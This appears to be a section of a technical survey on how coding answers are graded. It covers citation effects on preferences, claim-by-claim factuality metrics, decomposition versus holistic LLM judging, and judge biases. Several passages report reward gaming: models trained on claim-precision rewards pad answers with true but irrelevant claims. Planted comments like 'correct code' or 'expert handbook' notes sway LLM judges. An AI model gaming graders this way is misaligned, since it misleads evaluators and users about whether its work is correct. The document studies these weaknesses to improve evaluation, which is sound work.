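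Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, got a partly different result from expert readers. They analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers in a project named SciArena, and 169 more from a dataset named ResearchQA. Their analysis separates how many citations an answer has from how widely it spreads them over different sources. They measure the spread with entropy,

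$$C_D = \sum_{s} p_s \log_2 \frac{1}{p_s}$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $s$, and the sum runs over every source it cites. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2.

The experts preferred answers with a wider spread and fewer citations. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead on spread went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning. The same increase in its lead on number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. The effects were larger in the small ResearchQA set, at 11.7 points up and 6.5 points down. Experts there also marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

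The disagreement with Search Arena may come partly from what the researchers counted. An answer that cites six useful pages once each could do well with both groups. If it cites each page three more times, it has 24 citations to the same six pages, and that kind of increase was associated with losing among the experts.

The two studies also differ in how the models produced their answers. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved papers, so extra citations couldn't reflect a more thorough search. In Search Arena, each model did its own searching, so one that cited more pages may have found more. The search model sonar-pro won 64% of its contests on average with its larger search setting and 58% with the medium one. SciArena's experts judged scientific answers and could consult the cited sources, while visitors to Search Arena asked about whatever they liked. Both studies are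 correlational, and neither looks at coding answers separately.

### Comparing cited and uncited answers

A grader comparing two coding answers will often have one with links and one without. The votes in Search Arena suggest that links could sway the grader even if they support nothing in the answer. The results from SciArena suggest that many links could count against an answer. In either case, the grader might choose based on the links rather than on whether the code does what the user asked.

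The simplest precaution is to hide the links during the first comparison. When Miroyan and colleagues compared a model with and without search on Text Arena, a similar website for general chat, they turned off the search version's inline citations to avoid biasing the vote. The search version won 143 contests, lost 156 and tied 245, which is not a significant difference. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, search models beat the model without search by 126 to 90. The questions and opponents also differed between the two sites, so it's unclear how much of that lead came from the citations.

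Hiding links also matters when language models are the graders. Hou and colleagues gave four LLM judges the ResearchQA answers with altered reference lists. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered an answer's chances by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. A wrong address harms a reader who wants to check a claim more than a wrong year does, but the judges couldn't open the pages and could assess the references only by how they looked.

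The links still deserve a separate grade. A link to the right manual page helps a user who wants to understand the code, and a test log can save a reviewer time. After comparing the code, the grader can restore the links, open them and judge whether each one supports the statement beside it. An answer can lose points for leaving out an existing source, such as a security advisory, but it shouldn't be penalized where no source could exist.

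Suppose two assistants answer the request about duplicate customers. One writes `keep="first"` and links its three sentences of explanation to the right pandas pages. The other writes `keep="last"` and gives no links. A grader who sees the links may well prefer the first answer, since all of them are correct. If the links are hidden, the grader has to look at the code, and running both versions on Ana's two records shows that only `keep="last"` returns her record from 2026.

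## How claim-by-claim checking works, and what it does with code

A grader can check an answer claim by claim without seeing its links, using evidence from elsewhere. Researchers developed this method for prose such as biographies, where most sentences report facts. In a coding answer, the grader mostly checks the sentences around the code, so an answer with a faulty program can get full marks and a correct program with no explanation can get zero.

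### From a response to a set of verdicts

A language model reads the response and lists its claims. Some early extractors listed almost everything. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE, a checker Wei and colleagues published the same year, extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". The paper introduces an extractor that takes only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Three raters compared the two extractors' lists and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. On text written by GPT-4, the new extractor found about two claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

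Each claim then has to make sense on its own. If the explanation of the customer code had said "It drops the others", the extractor would have to replace "it" with `keep="first"` and say which rows the others are. VeriScore's extractor reads up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a more cautious extractor. Claimify removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence, and sets the sentence aside if the question and the surrounding text don't settle what it means. It also puts any context it adds in brackets, so for a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

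The evidence can come from a fixed collection, such as the Wikipedia pages in FActScore, or from a search. VeriScore sends each claim to Google and collects up to ten results. When people assessed these results for a sample of claims, the top result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the last result did so 13.3% of the time.

Finally, a model compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict. Song and colleagues' annotators found that the search results supported 55% of 320 claims and contradicted fewer than 3%. For the other 42%, the results were inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported".

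This merging can penalize correct statements about a user's own files. Suppose an assistant correctly says that the customer table has a column named `updated_at`. No web page mentions this table, so the checker marks the claim as unsupported, and the answer loses as much credit as it would for a made-up claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes a newer metric that reports the rates of contradicted and unsupported claims separately. That would at least show the evaluator that nothing had contradicted the statement.

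### Combining the verdicts

FActScore, the 2023 metric by Min and colleagues, is claim precision measured against a chosen source:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in response $y$, $C$ is the source, and the bracketed term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. On biographies, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search assistant PerplexityAI 71.5%, but ChatGPT declined about one request in seven, which presumably helped its score.

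The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Coding answers don't, because a claim about the default sorting order would count as much as a claim about whether the program keeps the right record.

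The formula also ignores omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model can score 1.0 by stating a single safe fact. SAFE tried to deal with this by adding a measure of recall. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in a response and $T$ is the total number of claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

$$F_1@K = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K} & \text{if } S > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } S = 0 \end{cases}$$

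where $K$ is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. A response with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 0.8. If $K$ is 16, its recall is 0.5 and its F1@K is about 0.62.

$K$ is hard to choose. In SAFE, it stands for the number of facts a user cares about, because nobody can usually list every claim an ideal answer should include, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they were testing, so one model's score depends on how many claims the other models' responses contain. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

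*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls the $K$ in F1@K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. But F1@K is still in use. *FactReasoner* (2025), which checks claims probabilistically, restates it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

A better measure of recall compares the response with a list of what it should contain. *Beyond Precision* extracts the relevant facts from the evidence and gives the important ones more weight. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* tests explanations of motor-racing strategy, where the race data lets the researchers list every fact that mattered. A comparable list for the customer request would need to include "the result keeps the latest record for each email". This requirement comes from the user, so searching for facts about pandas wouldn't produce it.

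### A correct answer with no claims

Suppose the user asks for code only, and the assistant returns only the two repaired lines. The extractor finds no claims, so claim precision is 0/0, which is undefined. F1@K is 0 by definition, because no claim is supported.

Whoever writes the scoring software has to decide how to score responses without claims, since their precision is undefined, and the choice can change the results greatly. Amatya and colleagues gave these responses a precision of zero. One of the models they tested had learned to answer almost everything in a word or so. Its precision on a set of fact-seeking instructions was 0.101 with the zeros included and 0.781 without them. A zero may be fair for a one-word answer to a question that needs several paragraphs, but a reply containing only code would get the same score, even if the code is right and the user wanted no explanation.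 Leaving such replies out isn't much better, because the average would then cover only answers that include some prose.

The same problem would arise if developers trained a model on these scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rewards a response partly with $S/(1+T)$, where the added 1 prevents division by zero. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use this reward:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

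where $N$ is the number of claims, $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. With their value of 0.6, a correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one takes away 0.6. A response that fails separate checks, for example on its format or relevance, gets −1 instead.

Both rewards are for factual questions. If they were applied to coding requests, correct code with no explanation would get zero from either formula. Adding three true remarks about the library would raise the score to 0.75 under the first formula and 1.2 under the second, whether or not the code was correct. Training on either reward would therefore encourage a model to explain more, but not to write better programs.

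### Scoring the customer answer

A checker that reads only the explanation gives the original customer answer 3/3, even though the code keeps the oldest records.

A more thorough extractor might add the unstated claim that the code keeps the latest record. That claim is false, so the score drops to 3/4. But a corrected answer could also get 3/4 if the assistant writes `keep="last"`, explains the code in three true sentences, and wrongly adds that pandas has had the `keep` argument since its first release. Older versions had `take_last` instead, but this error doesn't affect the user's table.

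The F1@K scores below assume that $K$ is 3.

| Answer | Does the code do what the user asked? | Supported claims | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, three true sentences | No | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| The same answer, with the unstated claim extracted | No | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Repaired code, three true sentences, one false aside | Yes | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| Repaired code alone | Yes | 0/0 | 0 |

Extracting the unstated claim helps less than it appears to in the table. A checker that relies on web searches will probably call the claim unsupported whether the code is faulty or repaired. Both answers would then lose a point, which is unfair to the repaired one. The checker can tell them apart only by working through the code or running it.

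### Treating the program as one claim

FacTool (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) checks four kinds of output and defines a claim differently for each. In a general answer, a claim is a single fact. In a mathematical solution, it is one calculation, and in a literature review, it is a paper's title, authors and year. For code, the claim is the whole snippet, which counts as correct if it runs properly and meets the user's request.

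To check a snippet, FacTool has a language model read the request and write three test inputs and three new solutions. It runs each solution on each input and takes the most common output for each input as the expected one. The original snippet passes if it gives the expected output for every input.

For the customer request, a test input might be the table with Ana's two records. If at least two of the three new solutions keep the 2026 record, that becomes the expected result, and the code with `keep="first"` fails. The new solutions help because the model writes them from the user's request, which the pandas documentation doesn't cover.

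The faulty code would still pass if none of the test tables contained a duplicate, or if most of the new solutions made the same mistake. Chern and colleagues saw both kinds of failure. For one problem, the test strings contained no capital letters. Another problem asked for a number in binary between two copies of "db", and every generated solution gave the wrong output for zero.

The FacTool paper tests the tool on ChatGPT's answers to the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with their own tests. With GPT-4 writing the inputs and solutions, FacTool scored an F1 of 92.11 out of 100 for recognising correct programs. Accepting every program would have scored about 80, so the error counts are more informative. The published rates imply that FacTool rejected 6 of 111 correct programs and accepted 12 of 53 faulty ones. (The paper's description of the dataset gives 109 and 55,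 so these counts may be slightly off.) When GPT-4 judged the programs without running anything, its best F1 was 85.26.

The score for code is 92.11 for both claims and responses, since each response is a single claim. In mathematics, the score is 98.97 for individual calculations but 80.36 for whole solutions. FacTool accepted no wrong calculations, but the rates imply that it accepted 20 of the 53 wrong solutions.

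In one of the problems, for example, Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses at 5 dollars each, and every second glass costs 60% of the price. ChatGPT multiplied the number of glasses by 5 and forgot the discount. The multiplication was correct, but FacTool didn't check whether it was the right calculation. The original customer answer has the same weakness, except that its correct parts are sentences about pandas rather than multiplication.

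The models in this experiment date from early 2023. Newer ones should write better tests and more accurate solutions, but voting still can't determine what an unclear request means. If Ana had an undated record, the most common output would show only how the model usually interprets "latest".

### Where splitting goes wrong

It's hard to say when a claim is small enough. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". An extractor can split this into two claims, one for each state, but it could split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson decided not to score extractors on how finely they split claims.

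Extraction methods differ widely in how many claims they produce. From nearly the same set of assistant answers, VeriScore's method extracted 7,420 claims, Claimify 12,406, SAFE 22,786 and another method, DnD, 27,717. Any score that divides by the number of claims therefore depends on the extraction method. For example, an extractor could break the sentence about `sort_values` into "pandas has a function named `sort_values`", "`sort_values` sorts rows" and "`sort_values` sorts in ascending order by default". The two extra claims would raise the faulty customer answer's score from 3/4 to 5/6.

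The same extractor can also produce different claims when run again on the same response. Amatya and colleagues scored a set of responses twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith opposes regulation in healthcare, a checker may find that evidence and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was right. To see how often this matters, they added the missing context to extracted claims and checked them again. With Google as the source, the verdict changed for between 11.5% and 13% of the claims, depending on the extractor.

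Small qualifying words can disappear too. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore-style splitting often weakens statements about how certain something is or who said it. In a coding answer, for example, an extractor might drop "by default" from "`sort_values` sorts in ascending order by default". The shortened claim is false for any program that specifies descending order.

Splitting also separates the two sentences of the customer answer that together reveal its mistake. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth. It adds that even a truth-preserving split might change what a reader would infer. A user who reads three accurate sentences under a block of code will probably infer that the code does what they asked.

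Extractors can still be accurate. *VetScore* (2026) is a checker for veterinary answers. Its developers examined 120 passages and the claims extracted from them, and found problems in 11, mostly minor, with no invented or missing claims. Correcting the faulty splits changed those passages' scores by 0.07 on average, and the average across all 120 by only 0.006.

Splitting a statement can also expose an error that the full statement hides. *CREDENCE* gives a scientific example in which a model reached the right verdict only after it separately checked the part about which way certain neurons degenerate. But the benefit depends on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checkers that had separate evidence for each part of a claim with checkers that had the same evidence for every part. When the verdicts on the parts contained errors,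 F1 dropped by only about 0.03 for one model with separate evidence. With shared evidence, F1 fell to about 0.44.

Earlier experiments in *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from splitting, and it made checking two to four times as expensive. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the effect also varies with input length and the strength of the checking model. Cost is easier to fix than accuracy. *VeriFastScore* (2025), for example, trains one model to extract and check all the claims in a response together.

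### Padding with true statements

If every supported claim counts equally, adding accurate claims makes a mistake count for less. Counting the unstated claim, the faulty customer answer has three supported claims out of four. Adding sixteen accurate remarks about pandas would raise the score to 19/20, or 95%, even though the program would still keep the wrong records.

Models can learn to add true but irrelevant claims when developers train them on scores from claim-by-claim checking. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy, including the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. After training with that one, 36% of the model's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the request. The reward rose with the number of these claims, although it also included a term for relevance. Models trained with other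 methods, and the untrained model, produced such claims about as often.

A relevance filter removes some of the padding. For methods that gave long answers, it lowered claim precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general instructions. The true effect is probably smaller, since two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. A filter also wouldn't help with the original customer answer, because all three sentences are about the code the user received.

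Liu and Wang's fixed penalty per claim is best at discouraging guesses. With a penalty of 0.6, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct. An obvious truth still gains 0.4, so they also need their separate relevance check.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a response makes twenty true claims, and a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

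$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

An evaluator who fails every response with an unsupported claim would therefore fail 46% of fully correct responses of this length, and 9% of those with three claims. Chern and colleagues use this strict rule for general answers and literature reviews, counting a whole response as false if any claim in it is false.

Allowing one unsupported claim lowers the failure rate for the twenty-claim response to 12%. But it also lets through a response with one real mistake, and in the customer answer one mistake is enough to give the user the wrong table. Averaging the verdicts has a similar drawback, because one serious error among twenty claims lowers the score by only five percentage points.

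Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. One outdated documentation page could make a checker reject several true claims in the same answer, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer responses. But 3% may be optimistic. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but wrong about 35% of those it rejected.

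The choice of evidence also affected the scores, more than the choice of training method did. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about twenty points for models that gave long answers, and it changed the ranking of the training methods. None of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model in the tests they had in common.

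### Checking that names exist

Some claims about code don't depend on the user's request or on the rest of the program. In a given version of a library, a function either exists or it doesn't. Suppose the assistant had answered the customer request with this line:

```python
customers = customers.keep_latest(by="email")
```

It reads well, but pandas has no function named `keep_latest`. A checker can find this out from the installed library:

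```python
hasattr(pd.DataFrame, "keep_latest")
```

A checker can look up a package in the package index and compare an argument with the function's list of arguments. It can sometimes check values too. In `drop_duplicates(keep="latest")`, both the function and the argument are real, but the documentation lists only `"first"`, `"last"` and `False` as valid values.

These checks avoid most of the problems with splitting prose. Ordinary software can list every import and function call in a program, so the claims don't change between runs. The evidence is also close to complete. A biographical claim may be true even if a web search finds nothing about it, but calling a function that is missing from the installed library will normally cause an error.

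The pandas library lets a program write `customers.email` for the email column, so a checker that looks only at the library's own names would wrongly report `email` as missing. A package's name in the package index can also differ from its name in code. For example, programs import PyYAML as `yaml`. The checker also needs the user's version of the library, because arguments such as `take_last` are added and removed between versions.

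Finding a package in the index doesn't show that it is safe or does what the assistant said, because anyone can publish a package under an unused name, including a name that a language model made up.

An evaluator can run these lookups on every answer with little effort before examining what the program does. The original customer code would pass them all.

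## Experiments comparing claim-by-claim and whole-response judging

The original customer code passes every name lookup but still keeps the wrong records, so a judge has to assess what its lines do together. A judge that reads the whole answer may do this better than one that checks a list of claims. Most direct comparisons of the two methods use factual questions, but at least one uses code.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

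One test case in Zhang's 2026 comparison is a question about when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference answer gives the date as 28 July 1923 but adds that work on the arch didn't begin until 26 October 1928. The answer under test gives only the 1923 date. When the model Opus 4.6 listed the answer's claims and looked for each one in the reference, it labelled the answer "supported". When it used a rubric to judge the answer as a whole, it labelled it "partially supported" and listed the arch as missing.

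Zhang also tested a judge that splits the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers each one, and another that splits both texts. All four designs call the model once and use the same question, reference and answer. The judge returns one of three labels: supported, partially supported or unsupported.

The test uses 200 questions from each of three datasets, ASQA, QAMPARI and TruthfulQA, with two answers to each question. One answer is an exact copy of the reference, so the right label is "supported". For ASQA and QAMPARI, the other answer contains only the first half of the correct answers, so the right label is "partially supported". For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the other answer is wrong, so the right label is "unsupported".

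The differences were largest on ASQA. The table gives the percentage of labels that each judge got right.

| What the judge splits | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| The reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

Half of the ASQA answers are exact copies of the reference, so a judge that called everything "supported" would score 50%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored only slightly higher when they split the answer. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way and Gemini Flash Lite only 12.5%, compared with 87% and 74.5% when they split the reference. Zhang also ran Sonnet 4.6 on two of the designs, where it scored 71.5% when splitting the answer and 81% with the rubric.

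In the Sydney case, a judge working from a list of the answer's claims has no reason to look for the arch, while a list made from the reference includes both dates. This is probably why splitting the answer into claims did so badly.

The prompts might also explain the gap, because the rubric mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer does not. Zhang checked this by trying other wordings on 50 ASQA answers. Opus 4.6 scored only 78% with a splitting prompt that asked for completeness, compared with 88% to 94% with the three versions of the rubric. Raising the limit on how much the judge could write didn't close the gap either.

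It's harder to explain why splitting both texts worked less well than splitting the reference alone, since in both designs the judge has to list what is missing. A long list of supported claims may make an incomplete answer look better than it is, but the experiment didn't test for a cause.

On QAMPARI, the rubric beat splitting the answer by only 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer did as well as the rubric or better. It led by about three points for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, and by a point or less for the other two judges, a difference that could be chance. One question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference says it depends on the country, and the wrong answer says the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 correctly called this answer unsupported when it split the answer, but called it "partially supported" when it used the rubric. A misconception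 is something the answer says, so it appears on a list of the answer's claims.

### How complete an answer should be

In the ASQA results, every omission counts as a fault. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers. One of the nine answered a question about when the required number of states ratified the 13th Amendment. It gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but left out the amendment's earlier passage, which the reference also covers. Zhang still accepted the answer.

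Under these labels, the ranking of the designs reversed. The table shows how many of the 60 labels the judges got right, from the lowest-scoring judge to the highest.

| What the judge splits | Automatic labels | Zhang's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 48–53 | 54–55 |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 50–55 | 52–53 |
| The reference | 55–59 | 50–52 |

This is weak evidence about which design people would prefer. Only one person labelled the answers, perhaps after seeing the judges' verdicts, and splitting the answer beat the rubric by only one or two answers. But the 13th Amendment case shows that splitting the reference can make an answer lose credit for leaving out something the user never asked about.

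Judges that split the reference also rejected most answers that models wrote freely. Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions and counted their full answers as supported, but these judges accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Nobody checked the full answers, so some may really have been incomplete. The shortened versions were also unreliable, because a quarter of them were the full answer with an extra full stop. Measured against these noisy labels, the rubric still did better than splitting the answer for all three judges.

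None of the questions asked for code, so applying the results to code is an inference. A new program usually has no reference answer, and the closest substitute is the user's request. If the results do carry over, an evaluator should split the request, rather than the answer, into parts to check.

### When splitting helps

Some experiments on factual claims do favour splitting them. *CREDENCE* cites ProgramFC, a 2023 system that breaks a complex claim into sub-questions and retrieves evidence for each one. ProgramFC was more accurate than methods that checked the claim as a whole.

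In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, splitting claims into parts raised F1 by about 0.06 over checking whole claims on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each part came with its own evidence. The gain nearly disappeared when every part came with the same evidence. On the MMM-Fact dataset, adding parts without their own evidence lowered F1 by about 0.07.

Splitting a claim can also lead the checker off topic. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into yes/no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards those. The model also tried several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered the claim's different aspects, so splitting added less.

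A better claim extractor may help a little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a model to split claims and reached an average F1 of 71.75%, against 69.76% with VeriScore's method. Both methods split the claims, so the result doesn't show whether splitting is better than not splitting.

Code looks more like the unfavourable case, because most claims about what a new program does share evidence, namely the program and the request. A claim about a library function is different because it can have its own reference page.

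### A direct comparison on code

*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as judges. Each judge saw two programs for the same problem, one correct and one with a subtle bug. For whole-response judging, it only had to pick the correct program.

For claim-by-claim checking, the researchers used MARCH, a published framework that runs three agents on each program. A solver reads the problem and the program and judges whether the program is correct. A proposer turns that judgment into a list of claims. A checker then tests each claim against the problem and the program, without seeing the solver's reasoning, so that it can't just repeat that reasoning. The program with more claims that pass wins.

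The model picked the correct program in 73.4% of comparisons when asked directly, and in 20.7% when it used MARCH. MARCH scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because it often rated the two programs equally, and a tie counts as a failure. But ties can't explain the whole gap between the two methods, because MARCH would have reached only about 60% even if every failure had been a tie settled by a coin toss.

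Aly and colleagues found that the proposer often generated the same questions about both programs, and that the checker accepted about 81% of the claims it tested. This could produce a tie. In the customer code, for example, "the code sorts by `updated_at`" and "the code looks for duplicates in the email column" are true whether the program has `keep="first"` or `keep="last"`. The proposer would have to generate a question about which of Ana's records is left to separate the two versions.

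The researchers then skipped every comparison in which the proposer had asked identical questions. This removed about half of the comparisons, and MARCH's accuracy was 36.9% on the rest, up from its earlier score.

The paper is only two pages long, and its text reports that MARCH gained less than one point between hard and easy problems, while its table shows a rise from 13.5% to 28.7%. The experiment covers only one framework and two small judges. A proposer that saw both programs and wrote claims about how they differ might do much better, so the result is stronger evidence against MARCH's way of splitting code than against splitting code in general.

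### Judges that read code without running it

The accuracy figures for MARCH come from *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark for whole-response judges. It contains 5,352 pairs of responses to programming-contest problems. In each pair, a judge has to pick the working program, the working repair or the correct unit test (here, an input with its expected output). The researchers used test suites to determine which programs and repairs worked, but the 26 judges couldn't run anything.

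The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82.1% across the three tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 79.9%. Models that didn't reason at length before answering, including some trained specifically as judges, stayed below 60%. All of these models are now old, so the differences between ways of judging are more useful than the scores.

On the program-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% on easy pairs and 62.2% on hard ones. Part of this drop is expected, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many strong judges got them right. Choosing among several programs was also harder than choosing between two. When the judges had to prefer a correct program over every incorrect one in a set of five written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, none succeeded more than 45% of the time.

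Comparing two programs directly worked better than scoring each one separately. When judges scored each program from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. The model QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and gave equal scores in the rest. When asked to choose between the two programs, it picked the correct one 76.9% of the time. Someone who receives only one answer can't use this method, because it requires a second program.

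Another problem with judging a single program is that models can reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether a Python function met its stated requirement. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct version and a buggy one. The models often rejected the correct versions, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The longest prompt asks for these only if the model answers "no", which may suggest to the model that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's fix on tests before accepting the rejection.

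A grader also has to decide whether to show the judge the explanation around the code. Jiang and colleagues tested this with twelve judges on the program-writing task. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did slightly better with the code alone (82.0%) than with the full response (80.6%). An explanation, including the one in the customer answer, can help a judge follow a program, but it can also reassure the judge about a program that is wrong.

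### What sways a judge

In *CodeJudgeBench*, swapping the order of the two programs changed the accuracy of some judges by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Remarks about an answer can also affect how a model judges it. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the same pairs and left the code unchanged, but added to the prompt a short note about each response. One note called the first response a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. On hard repair tasks, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 43% to 62% when the correct repair was called refined, and fell from 55% to 37% when the wrong repair was.

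Another note said that the first response followed an expert handbook. On repair tasks of all difficulties, this note raised accuracy from 74% to 79% when the first response was correct and lowered it from 80% to 73% when that response was wrong. A link beside a block of code might have a similar effect.

Praising a response didn't always help it. A GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note said the correct response had rich formatting and engaging trivia. Small differences in this study are hard to trust because one general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of inputs.

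An assistant can also put such remarks in the code itself. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and changed the solutions in ways that didn't affect what they did. Adding the comment "correct code" to Python programs raised the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted from 85% to 92%, but lowered the share of incorrect programs that it rejected from 63% to 51%.

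A comment that described the wrong task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java programs without such comments and 59.8% with them. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't solve the problem.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer work suggests that the weakness persists. The 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* reports that variable names and misleading comments affected every judge it tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges are still biased by an answer's position and length, though less than weaker ones.

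### Trade-offs between the two methods

Splitting should make an error easier to locate, since the evaluator can see which claim failed. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* lists this among researchers' reasons for splitting. But a whole-response judge can name an error too, as Opus 4.6 did with the missing arch. Zhang scored only the final labels, so the experiment doesn't show which lists of faults were more accurate. An evaluator who asks for faults in code also has to allow for the false complaints that Jin and Chen found.

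Splitting the answer into claims is the worst choice for detecting omissions. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers with this method, 46.5% with the rubric and 87% when it split the reference instead. The advantage of splitting the reference depends on the reference containing what the user wanted and little else.

Faulty combinations, such as ascending order with `keep="first"`, are a reason to judge code as a whole. In the experiment by Aly and colleagues, asking the model directly worked far better than checking claims. But the model still picked the correct program in only 45% of the hard pairs, so having a model read the code is a poor substitute for running it.

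Splitting a response into claims takes more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) when there are more claims to list. The table gives the average number of tokens GPT-4.1 used per judgement in Zhang's experiment.

| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 285 | 475 | 676 |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 292 | 410 | 420 |
| The reference | 286 | 526 | 701 |
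| Both | 378 | 701 | 981 |

These are single calls with the reference supplied. A checker that searches the web for every claim takes more calls. MARCH runs three agents on each program, so comparing two programs takes at least six calls, while a direct judge needs one.

Neither method is always consistent. Claim extractors can list different claims on a second run, and whole-response judges can change their choice when the order of the answers is swapped. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this order effect. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly is less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that extra votes add little when errors are correlated.

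A list of claims also gives an evaluator a record to inspect. Aly and colleagues could see from MARCH's logs that the proposer had asked the same questions about both programs, and they could stop those comparisons before the checker ran. An evaluator who sees only a verdict would not get that warning. Evaluators can read a written rationale, but it may sound just as convincing when the verdict is wrong.

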